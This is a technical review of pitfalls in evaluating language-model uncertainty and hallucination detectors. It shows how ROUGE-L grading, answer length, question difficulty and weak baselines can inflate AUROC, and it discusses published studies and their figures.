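Many studies grade free text with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and the reference share in the same order. If that sequence has m words, the usual version of the score is

F1 = 2m / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Under ROUGE-L, an answer counts as right if its F1 reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors, gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference "1813". The model answers correctly in a twelve-word sentence that ends in "1813", but the answer's F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, so it counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, every answer of more than five words scores below 0.3. The wrong answer "23 episodes", however, scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

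Suppose a model gives 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. Length then doesn't help predict correctness, so ranking shorter answers as more likely to be correct gives an AUROC of 0.50. Now suppose a grader marks 20 of the 30 long correct answers as wrong.

| Label | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 30 | 30 |
| Truly wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Marked right | 30 | 10 |
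| Marked wrong | 20 | 40 |

An answer marked right has a 30/40 chance of being short, and an answer marked wrong has a 40/60 chance of being long. In pairs with one of each, the answer marked right is shorter 50% of the time, and the two tie 42% of the time. Counting each tie as half, AUROC rises to 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71, although length still has no relation to correctness.

If the grader had instead marked ten short and ten long correct answers wrong, AUROC would have stayed at 0.50. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove the general result. Let a be the share of answers marked right that are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the predictor's score, their formula simplifies to

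measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With 20 random mistakes of this kind, a is 1 and b is 40/60, so every predictor keeps two-thirds of its advantage over chance. Two predictors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would have measured AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.63. Their order stays the same as long as a + b is above 1, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. Santilli and colleagues call this estimate noisy but unbiased. The expected ranking is unbiased, but the AUROC itself moves towards 0.5.

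When a grader's mistakes depend on something that also affects the predictors' scores, some predictors look better than they are and others look worse. Sequence probability favours short answers, so it looks better with a grader that rejects long ones, while perplexity can favour long answers and may then look worse with the same grader. Length is the best-documented shared cause, but rare words could be another, since they could raise a model's uncertainty and reduce its answer's overlap with the reference.

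### Seven graders on the same answers

Santilli and colleagues tested how much the grader matters by holding everything else fixed. They applied seven graders to eight prediction methods, using four models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B) and four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA). Some graders count the words shared by the model's answer and the reference answer, and others compare numerical representations of the two. The remaining two graders, AlignScore and Qwen2.5-72B prompted to grade, are judging models.

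The ranking of the methods depended on the grader, and sequence probability, perplexity and probes changed rank the most. Answer length was competitive under graders based on shared words or numerical similarity, but ranked last when models judged the answers.

To find out which graders to trust, the group collected human labels for 450 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, with four annotators per answer. Grades from the two judging models matched the human labels best, followed by those from the recall version of ROUGE-L with a threshold of 1. This version accepts only answers that contain every word of the reference in order, but they can include any number of other words. That removes the length penalty, but a model can exploit it by listing several candidate answers. These three graders also ranked the prediction methods more consistently.

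Many of the other graders' mistakes came from the threshold. The best threshold differed between datasets and depended on how wordy the answers were. Some thresholds from earlier papers gave nearly every answer the same label, so the labels agreed with people's judgments no better than chance.

A judging model can still share other biases with a predictor. If one model grades the answers and supplies the confidence scores, the same misconception can affect both. Santilli and colleagues also suggest that vocabulary or writing style could mislead a judge when the predictor relies on confidence expressed in words. They recommend checking the judge against human labels on each new task.

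### Known detectors under two graders

*The Illusion of Progress* grades the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table gives AUROCs on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, for prompts without examples. Length-normalised entropy averages token uncertainty over several samples. The last three detectors measure how spread out the hidden states are, across samples for EigenScore and within one response for the other two.

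| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Effective rank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.628 | 0.508 |

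For both models, the method with the highest AUROC depended on how answers were graded. It was effective rank under ROUGE-L and semantic entropy under the judge.

The paper describes the fall in the AUROC of Mistral's perplexity from 0.852 to 0.584 as a 45.9% drop, which is the difference, 0.268, divided by the lower AUROC. The drop is 31% of the starting value and 76% of the starting advantage over chance, so the raw AUROCs are clearer.

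ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers right and the judge marked 39.0% right, so ROUGE-L rejected at least four-fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. Answer length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.934 under ROUGE-L and 0.634 under the judge. Most of length's apparent predictive power under ROUGE-L came from identifying the answers that ROUGE-L rejected for being long.

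Showing the model five short example answers reduced the problem, because it made the model's answers more like the reference answers. For Llama on NQ-Open, the two graders' accuracy figures became almost equal (28.1% and 29.2%), and the mean AUROC of perplexity over three datasets was 0.78 under both graders. For Mistral, the gap narrowed but stayed large.

On 200 Mistral answers, human labels agreed more closely with the judge (0.72) than with ROUGE-L (0.14). This sample exaggerates the difference because the researchers deliberately chose answers on which the two graders disagreed.

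Several detectors also correlated strongly with length. Pearson correlations for Llama and Mistral were 0.83 and 0.89 for EigenScore, 0.76 and 0.80 for effective rank, and 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. For perplexity they were 0.84 and −0.42. The negative correlation is hard to reconcile with the results for Mistral. If longer answers had lower perplexity and ROUGE-L rejected long answers, low perplexity should have gone with answers marked wrong, giving an AUROC below 0.5. But the study reports no detector AUROC below 0.5. The study may report whichever direction worked better on each dataset, in which case 0.852 could mean that higher perplexity went with answers marked right. A user without labels could not have known to reverse the score.

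The study also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which makes them longer without changing their content. Repetition makes it harder for a correct answer to pass ROUGE-L grading. A correct three-word answer with a one-word reference has an F1 of 0.50, and repeating it once lowers the F1 to 0.29, just below the threshold. After four repetitions, AUROC had risen from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open, from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA.

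*The Illusion of Progress* doesn't name the detector behind these figures. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's, but perplexity scored only 0.516 on SQuAD in the main results. The experiment shows that repetition can inflate AUROC under ROUGE-L, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Length under a fairer grader

Answer length ranked last among the predictors in one study when judging models graded the answers, while *The Illusion of Progress* calls it competitive under its own judge. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a predictor can rank last with an AUROC well above 0.5, and a mediocre one can be competitive if many of the others are weak. Without example answers, length had a mean AUROC of 0.64 for both models in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared with semantic entropy's 0.76 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral.

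The prompts differed too. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which limits how much length can vary. In the other study, the models were told to answer "as briefly as possible" but often didn't. A long answer to such a prompt may show that the model couldn't produce a short one.

Refusals may also contribute to length's predictive power. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, and a sentence explaining that the model can't answer is longer than a name or a date. With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. But refusals can't explain the whole effect. Without examples, Mistral refused only two of the 3,842 TriviaQA questions, and length still had an AUROC of 0.673.

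### Reasoning training or answer format

Both studies used short factual questions. In 2026, Siddartha Devic and colleagues proposed using the length of a reasoning model's trace as a simple confidence score. Althoubi reports that Devic's group tested six models on ten benchmarks of knowledge and multiple-choice questions. Length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and the group attributed the difference to reasoning training.

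Althoubi disagrees, based on these AUROCs for length on MATH-500:

| Model | Reasoning | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 0.929 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | Yes | 0.897 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.865 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | Yes | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.838 |

The averages are almost equal, at 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. The best result came from a Gemma model that, according to Althoubi, had no reasoning training. Across all eight models, length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on the three open-ended mathematics benchmarks and between 0.521 and 0.798 on the two multiple-choice exams. The figures from Devic and colleagues fall within the multiple-choice range. Althoubi therefore attributes the difference between the studies to answer format, saying that length varies widely with difficulty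 in open-ended mathematics but much less on multiple-choice questions.

The Gemma results suggest that answer length can predict correctness without reasoning training, but they don't show that the training has no effect. The Qwen3 pairs can't test this, because switching reasoning off leaves the trained weights in place. Switching it on raised the AUROC by 0.030 for the 8B Qwen3 model and 0.011 for the 32B model, which is the direction Devic and colleagues would expect.

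These results don't isolate the effect of format either, because all the open-ended benchmarks were mathematics, while the exams also covered other subjects. Lucky guesses also lower any predictor's AUROC on a multiple-choice exam. Giving the same mathematics problems with and without answer options would separate the effect of format from that of subject.

The exact-match grader in this study doesn't penalise long answers as ROUGE-L does, but it marks a response wrong if it can't find a usable answer, and such responses are often long. On GPQA Diamond, 7% of Gemma-3-12B's responses matched none of the options. On AIME, Olmo-3-Think-7B gave no answer in 9% of its responses, mostly because it ran out of tokens. These responses made up nearly a third of its errors there, and they are easy to detect from their length. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of responses reached the token limit, so unfinished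 responses affect those results less.

Length also transferred poorly from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks combined. Its AUROC fell in all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. Of the four predictors compared, which included agreement and the probe, length had the largest drop in six models and was within 0.003 of the largest in the other two.

### Removing length from a score

A new predictor may rank answers well only because its score follows answer length. One way to check is to fit a line that predicts the score from length, subtract the predicted score from the actual one, and compute the AUROC of the remainder, called the residual. This method is called residualising.

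For example, suppose a model uses two hedging words per 1,000 tokens on average. A response of 1,000 tokens with two hedging words has a residual of zero, and so does a response of 8,000 tokens with 16. If the longer response has 20, its residual is 4, the number of hedging words beyond what its length predicts.

On MATH-500, the number of hedging words predicted Qwen3-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after Althoubi residualised the count on length. The simpler correction of dividing the count by length lowered the AUROC to 0.611. In the linear combination of six predictors, which included length, the weight on hedging was within 0.04 of zero for seven of the eight models. For these models, the number of hedging words was mostly a proxy for length.

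Hedging can be linked to wrong answers independently of length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares the density of hedging words in right and wrong attempts, controlling for length, model and item. On H-ARC's visual puzzles, wrong attempts had 0.44 more hedging words per 1,000 characters than right attempts. On a second task, the difference was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.33).

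Residualising on length can overcorrect. For Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the AUROC of hedging from 0.467 to 0.148, so the residual ranked most pairs backwards. Ties are a likely cause. If most responses contain no hedging words, their raw scores are equal, and subtracting a prediction based on length sorts them by length in reverse. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model on MATH-500, so reversed length would have 0.107, close to the 0.148 observed. A residual AUROC below 0.5 may therefore come from the correction rather than the predictor.

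The shape of the fitted curve also matters. Roman Vashurin, Maiya Goloburda and colleagues proposed a linear correction in *Uncertainty-LINE* (2025). According to Althoubi, they found that quadratic and cubic curves did no better, but warned that a straight line might not be enough for multi-step reasoning. If a score rises quickly over the first 1,000 tokens and then levels off, a line overestimates it for the shortest and longest responses and underestimates it for those in between, so the residual still depends on length.

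Althoubi replaces scores and lengths with their ranks before fitting the line. If a score depends only on length and always rises with it, the two sets of ranks are identical and the residual is zero, even if the relationship is not linear.

Even a perfect correction for length removes some of agreement's real ability to predict errors, because hard questions can lead to both long answers and disagreement among samples. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning off, agreement had an AUROC of 0.868 on MMLU-Pro and about 0.82 after residualising on length. The first figure measures how well agreement works by itself, and the second measures what it adds to length.

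Another check is to compare only right and wrong answers of similar length. *U-Space* points out that this comparison is still observational, because answers of equal length can differ in other ways. Its experiment keeps the question and the final answer fixed and lengthens the reasoning with text that should not change the model's certainty. As the text grew, some of the scores it tested rose and others fell, because they combine information from individual tokens differently.

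## Question difficulty

A predictor that only recognises hard questions can reach a high AUROC without any information about the answer it scores. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives an example with two real programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second task once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.1. Ten attempts succeeded and ten failed, which makes 100 pairs of a success and a failure:

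| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | Second task | 81 | Success |
| First task | First task | 9 | Tie |
| Second task | Second task | 9 | Tie |
| Second task | First task | 1 | Failure |

With ties at half credit, AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. But the predictor gives the one failed attempt at the first task the same score as the nine that succeeded.

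A question-only baseline predicts whether a model's answer is correct using only the question. The entropy of a set of sampled answers is computed from the model's output, but it behaves like a question-only baseline because it is the same for every answer in the set.

### Within-question and between-question AUROC

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits AUROC into a part that difficulty can explain and a part that it can't. AUROC is an average over all pairs of a right and a wrong attempt. Both attempts in a pair answer either the same question or different questions. If W pairs share a question and have an AUROC of A_within, and B pairs don't and have an AUROC of A_between, the total over all pairs is W × A_within + B × A_between. Dividing by the number of pairs gives

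A_pooled = λ × A_within + (1 − λ) × A_between, where λ = W / (W + B)

A question-only baseline gives the same score to both answers in any pair that shares a question, so its A_within is exactly 0.5. In the programming example, λ is 0.18 and A_between is 81/82 (about 0.99), which again gives 0.90.

Suppose 5% of pairs share a question, and a predictor has an AUROC of 0.5 within questions and 0.9 between them. Its pooled AUROC is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.88. If the predictor could also pick out every wrong attempt at a given question, its AUROC within questions would be 1, but its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.025, to 0.905.

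In most test sets, λ is far below 5%. If every question has the same number of attempts, λ can't exceed 1 divided by the number of questions, so it can reach 5% only with 20 questions or fewer. One of the agent datasets has 500 tasks with ten attempts each, and only about 0.07% of its pairs share a task. On that dataset, improving the ranking within tasks from chance to perfect would raise pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

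Bulut calls one attempt per question the standard design. Under this design, no pair shares a question, so λ is 0 and the within-question part can't be measured from the data. Researchers can collect more attempts per question or test whether the predictor adds anything to a good question-only baseline.

Within-question AUROC is limited to questions with both right and wrong attempts, which made up only 15.4% of the questions in Cacioli's trivia data. The result also depends somewhat on whether each question, each wrong attempt or each pair of right and wrong attempts counts equally.

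The same split applies to datasets. Suppose a quarter of pairs come from the same dataset. Method A scores 0.80 within datasets and 0.60 between them, and method B scores 0.60 within and 0.80 between. The pooled AUROC is 0.65 for A and 0.75 for B, although A ranks answers better within a dataset. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals and doesn't use pooled AUROC as its main measure.

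A predictor can also appear skilled when several models are pooled, because strong models succeed more often than weak ones. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a score that combined each agent's ability with a constant task difficulty had an AUROC of 0.715. Replacing the constant with each benchmark's average difficulty raised AUROC to 0.806, although the score still didn't distinguish between tasks within a benchmark. A within-question comparison should therefore also hold the model fixed.

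### Uses for which difficulty is enough

Routing sends each question to one of several models before any of them has answered. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* tests this with a separate probe for each model, which reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and estimates the model's chance of success. The router subtracts a cost penalty from each estimate and picks the model with the highest score. On the MATH benchmark, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting for about 70% less money. On the easier GSM8K, it chose Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which got 94.5% right for $0.34, while GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning got 94.4% right for $2.40.

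*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* measured token-level certainty in four ways on five reasoning models, using AIME and GPQA Diamond. In all 20 combinations of measure and model, certainty was better at ranking questions by the model's accuracy than at ranking right responses above wrong ones to the same question. Information about difficulty appeared early in a response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. Difficulty can also be used to decide how many answers to sample.

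The group therefore used certainty at the start to decide how many responses to generate, and certainty near the end to weight their votes. This reached 79.54% accuracy with 17.6% of the tokens used by a majority vote among 256 responses, which reached 78.71%. The savings came from choosing how many responses to generate. Weighting the votes raised average accuracy, but the benefit depended on the model.

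Estimates of question difficulty alone can be enough for deciding when to abstain, because withholding answers to hard questions raises the accuracy of the remaining answers. They can't help choose among several attempts at the same question, since all the attempts share the same difficulty.

Stopping a run that is going wrong also requires information about that run. The agent study replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets and found that choosing which tasks to use tokens on worked better than only aborting runs. Early stopping was worthwhile only when within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, far above the near-chance scores of the early monitors. A weak monitor also aborts runs that would have succeeded, and those losses can cancel out the benefit of the tokens saved.

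A claim that a model knows it has made an error needs the same kind of evidence. Hidden states might show that the model often gets this kind of problem wrong without showing whether the current attempt contains a mistake.

### Three tests of early prediction

Published studies report that probes on hidden states can predict, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, whether a chain of reasoning will succeed, sometimes after only a few tokens. Bulut's September 2026 preprint tests how far question difficulty could explain these results.

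The first test measures how well a predictor can do without access to the reasoning. Bulut took 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 responses to 91,573 mathematics problems and scored each response by the pass rate of the other responses to the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range reported in the probe studies. For 92% of the problems there was only one other response, so the score was 1 if that response was right and 0 if it was wrong. The high AUROC means that two responses to the same problem were usually both right or both wrong. On 64 GPQA Diamond questions, with 256 Llama-3.3-70B responses each, the same method had an AUROC of 0.917.

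This score slightly understates how well question difficulty predicts correctness. If one of two responses to a question is right, the right one scores 0 because the other is wrong, and the wrong one scores 1. Within-question AUROC is therefore 0 instead of 0.5, but so few pairs share a question that the pooled AUROC hardly changes.

The second test reconstructs an experiment from David (2025), *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. David collected one response to each of 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84. The best baseline, which combined token entropy with length, reached 0.59.

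Neither of those baselines measures problem difficulty directly. Qwen3-8B, one of David's two models, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, a predictor that uses only which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. David reports results within each half, 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, but difficulty still varies within a half.

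Bulut used a public collection of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses to 128 MATH problems, with 256 responses per problem, to separate a problem's difficulty from differences between attempts at it. The pooled results below use eight responses per problem. The within-question results use all 256 responses to each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers.

| Reasoning tokens read | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
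|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the probe matched David's result on the pooled data but did no better than chance among answers to the same question. Bulut suggests that the hidden state still reflects the prompt at that point, and reflects it less as the model writes more.

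However, the reconstruction doesn't reproduce David's later results. David's AUROC stayed around 0.8 past 100 tokens, while Bulut's had fallen to about 0.55. The two experiments used different models. David also limited responses to 512 tokens, so some of the wrong answers may have been unfinished, which could make them easier to predict. Bulut's explanation is convincing for the four-token result but less convincing for the later ones.

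A probe trained on many problems may also learn to recognise difficulty and miss a weaker sign of error. In a check added after the main results, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state, which removes whatever the responses to that problem have in common, and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's within-question AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32 (95% interval 0.522 to 0.588), and between 0.52 and 0.54 at later positions.

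Bulut then trained a separate probe for each problem. After four tokens, early signs of failure were concentrated in three of the 22 problems, where the probes had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. The model rarely got these three problems wrong, and they accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 wrong responses. In two of them, wrong responses were four to six times shorter than right ones, apparently because the model answered without reasoning.

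Bulut fixed the analysis for the third test before looking at the results. The test used MATH problems and two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The question-only baseline used the problem's difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text and the model's name. The other predictor also used 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as average token entropy and how much the hidden state changed from token to token.

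On 33 held-out runs, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.828. Adding the early signals raised it by 0.026, with a 95% interval of −0.054 to +0.167. This test showed no clear gain, but it was too small to rule out a substantial one. The comparison was also unstable: when the difficulty level was left out, the baseline's AUROC rose to 0.914 and the early signals lowered it by 0.035.

Bulut, the preprint's only author, acknowledges that larger models, other subjects or later positions might give different results. The two models in the third test and the model that supplied hidden states for the reconstruction all ran in compressed 4-bit form. The within-question probe tests covered only mathematics. The within-question result is the strongest evidence because it rests on 5,632 responses and doesn't depend on finding a good measure of difficulty.

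### Question-only baselines from weak to strong

Prompt length is the easiest question-only baseline to compute and usually the weakest. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* compares it with a classifier trained on weighted word counts and a linear probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Each method gives all attempts at a question the same score. The table shows their AUROCs for several models, averaged over three benchmarks for mathematics and measured on LiveCodeBench for programming.

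| Model | Task | Prompt length | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | Mathematics | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | Mathematics | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Programming | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
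| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programming | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Programming | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

In the Qwen2.5 mathematics rows, the prediction target is whether a single response is right. In the GPT-OSS rows, it is whether a majority vote among five responses is right, and in the programming rows, it is whether at least one of five attempts passes.

On programming tasks, the probe beat prompt length by 0.22 to 0.29. It beat word counts by only 0.05 and 0.06 for two models and trailed them by 0.02 for the third. Comparing the probe only with prompt length would have made it look much more informative than the text of the question. On mathematics, however, prompt length beat both other methods for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

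Categories and difficulty labels can add information that simple text features miss. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, divides 784 factual questions into well-known facts, obscure facts and facts from after the model's training cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62.2% of the questions about well-known facts, 33.3% of those about obscure facts and 19.5% of those about post-cutoff facts. Given these rates and the group sizes, the category alone would predict correctness with an AUROC of about 0.68.

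Researchers can also use such labels to divide the test set by difficulty. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares a probe with a judging model on MATH problems at five levels, for three models. The probe scored higher in all 15 comparisons, by 0.021 to 0.188, so its advantage wasn't confined to easy problems. But problems at the same level can differ in how hard they are for a particular model.

Human difficulty ratings are an imperfect guide to which questions are hard for a model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* trained probes to predict how hard the same mathematics competition questions were for students and for a model. Predictions of difficulty for students had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true values, but predictions of the model's success rate reached only 0.40 to 0.64. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, its probe's predictions of difficulty for the model diverged further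 from difficulty for students. Controlling for human ratings may therefore fail to account for much of the difficulty for a model, especially a reasoning model.

A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt is often the strongest question-only baseline available for new questions. It can learn which questions are hard for a specific model. A method that reads hidden states during reasoning should therefore be compared with a probe on the state before reasoning starts. Bulut's third test had no such baseline, which the preprint lists as a limitation.

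If attempts at a question are independent and each succeeds with the same probability, no question-only baseline can rank attempts better than that probability, the question's true pass rate. Other attempts at the same question can be used to estimate it, but grading them requires the answer key. On the 1,024 responses where Bulut's probe scored 0.849, the pass rate of each problem's other 255 responses scored 0.981. With only one or two other attempts, the estimate is noisy and can score much lower than the true pass rate would.

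### Three probe studies and their baselines

Three single-author preprints from 2026 report how much a probe adds to a simpler baseline, but their baselines differ greatly in strength.

| Study | Baseline | Probe's reported advantage | Within-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Prompt length | 0.224 AUROC | None, one attempt per task |
| Looped models | Token probabilities | 0.153 AUROC | 74% of 73 pairs ranked correctly |
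| Looped models | Token probabilities and question features | 0.053 AUROC | Same test |
| Small-model confabulation | Best of four prompt baselines | 2.4 points of accuracy | None, one answer per question |

The figures for code correctness and confabulation compare the probe with the baseline, while those for looped models show the gains from adding hidden states to the baseline.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* has the largest advantage and the weakest baseline. Removing the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.842, so length explains little of the advantage. But the study didn't test word counts or LiveCodeBench's labels of easy, medium and hard. Word counts scored 0.83 to 0.86 for three other models on the same benchmark, so they could plausibly remove much of the advantage.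 The selection of tasks also differed, so only a direct comparison would show how much.

That probe also uses only the question. Comparing it with a stronger baseline could show whether the hidden state contains more information about difficulty than the text does, but not whether the model recognises a faulty program, because the model hasn't written one when the probe is applied.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* uses the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether its answer to a logic puzzle is correct. On a first set of questions, hidden states raised AUROC from 0.515 to 0.758. A stricter test on a second set of 1,164 questions included question features in the baseline. Question features and token probabilities together scored 0.681, almost the same as hidden states alone (0.683), and combining all three gave 0.734.

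The gain of 0.053 had a 95% interval of −0.006 to +0.109. It also depended on an arbitrary detail of how the software divided the questions for training. Across 31 random divisions, the interval excluded zero in 16. One of the features was which option is correct. Including it is a fair control in an experiment, but it isn't available for a new question.

The study also added the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which raised this baseline to 0.709. The first 48 tokens of reasoning still added 0.049, with an interval of 0.008 to 0.089. Together with the within-question result, this suggests that those tokens contain information beyond the question's difficulty.

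The visible text contains much of the same information. A word-count classifier that read the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 within-question pairs correctly, compared with 74% for the probe. The probe's result did not clearly hold in other settings. It ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs with a second version of the model, and both intervals included 50%.

Kazei compares each probe with the best of four baselines: word counts, numerical features of the text, those features plus the subject, and those features plus the subject and category. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was more accurate than the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points on all questions and by 3.0 points on questions from before the training cutoff, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions. Accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points depending on which part of the data was used for testing, so these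 results are not clear evidence that the probe improves on the baselines.

The probe's advantage over these text features varies widely among small models. On balanced samples from PopQA, another set of factual questions, it was 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the advantage was only 5.8 points for the larger Qwen3-4B. About 83% of the advantage for Llama remained after Kazei removed refusals from the evaluation. Llama's hidden states therefore seem to contain much more information than the text features about which questions it can answer. The probe reads those states before the model answers, so this is still information about the question.

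## How a weak comparator inflates a gain

EigenScore, the detector that measures how spread out a model's hidden states are across sampled answers, had a mean AUROC of 0.694 for Mistral over three question sets in *The Illusion of Progress*. The prompts contained five example answers, and a judging model graded the results. The same study ran several simpler scores on the same questions:

| Comparator | Mean AUROC | EigenScore's lead |
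|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.635 | +0.059 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.659 | +0.035 |
| Answer length | 0.693 | +0.001 |
| Mean length of the ten samples | 0.713 | −0.019 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.732 | −0.038 |

A paper that compared EigenScore only with perplexity could claim a clear gain. With answer length as the comparator, it would have to report a tie, and with semantic entropy, a loss. The gain over a weak comparator has two parts:

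new − weak = (new − strongest) + (strongest − weak)

For perplexity, this is 0.059 = −0.038 + 0.097. The second part compares two existing methods, so it has nothing to do with EigenScore.

These results come from a single run and have no confidence intervals. Another table in the study lists 0.645 for perplexity, which would reduce the gain over it to 0.049. The tie with length holds only on average, since EigenScore led by 0.022 on NQ-Open and trailed by 0.023 on TriviaQA.

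The strongest comparator changes with the model, so choosing a single good one wouldn't solve the problem. Perplexity was one of the weakest scores for Mistral but the best for Llama, at 0.784. EigenScore reached 0.747 for Llama, 0.076 above answer length but 0.037 below perplexity. Anyone claiming a gain therefore has to run several simple scores on each model.

### Missing comparators

A long list of baselines can still leave out the ones that matter. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGaze*, trained a neural network on a graph of hidden states and attention weights to detect hallucinations. Their results for Llama2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, show how the lead shrinks as the comparator improves:

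| Comparator | What it uses | AUROC | CausalGaze's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.568 | 0.313 |
| Semantic entropy | Several samples | 0.622 | 0.259 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states and labels | 0.782 | 0.099 |
| ICR Probe | Internal states and labels | 0.814 | 0.066 |
| HaluGNN | Hidden states, attention and labels | 0.880 | 0.0002 |

HaluGNN is an earlier graph method by some of the same people. Without HaluGNN, the smallest lead in the table would have been 0.066.

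The abstract claims a 3.3% improvement in AUROC on TruthfulQA over the best existing methods. Only one of the three models tested, Qwen2-7B, shows a gain of about that size, with AUROC rising from 0.839 to 0.868, a relative gain of 3.4%. Averaged over the three models, the gain over HaluGNN on this dataset was 0.016. CausalGaze beat HaluGNN in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, which is some evidence of a real improvement, but in eight of them its lead was smaller than the ± figure printed beside its own result.

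### Unequal labels

CausalGaze learns from graded answers, while perplexity and semantic entropy don't use them. SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 classifier, also learns from graded answers and scores 0.160 higher than semantic entropy. That is more than half of CausalGaze's 0.259 lead over semantic entropy.

The comparator can also have an advantage over the new method. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, proposed a confidence score that needs no labels and trained a probe to predict it from hidden states. They compared this probe with one trained on correctness labels. On data like the training data, the two had similar Brier scores, which is a good result for the new method because the comparator had better information.

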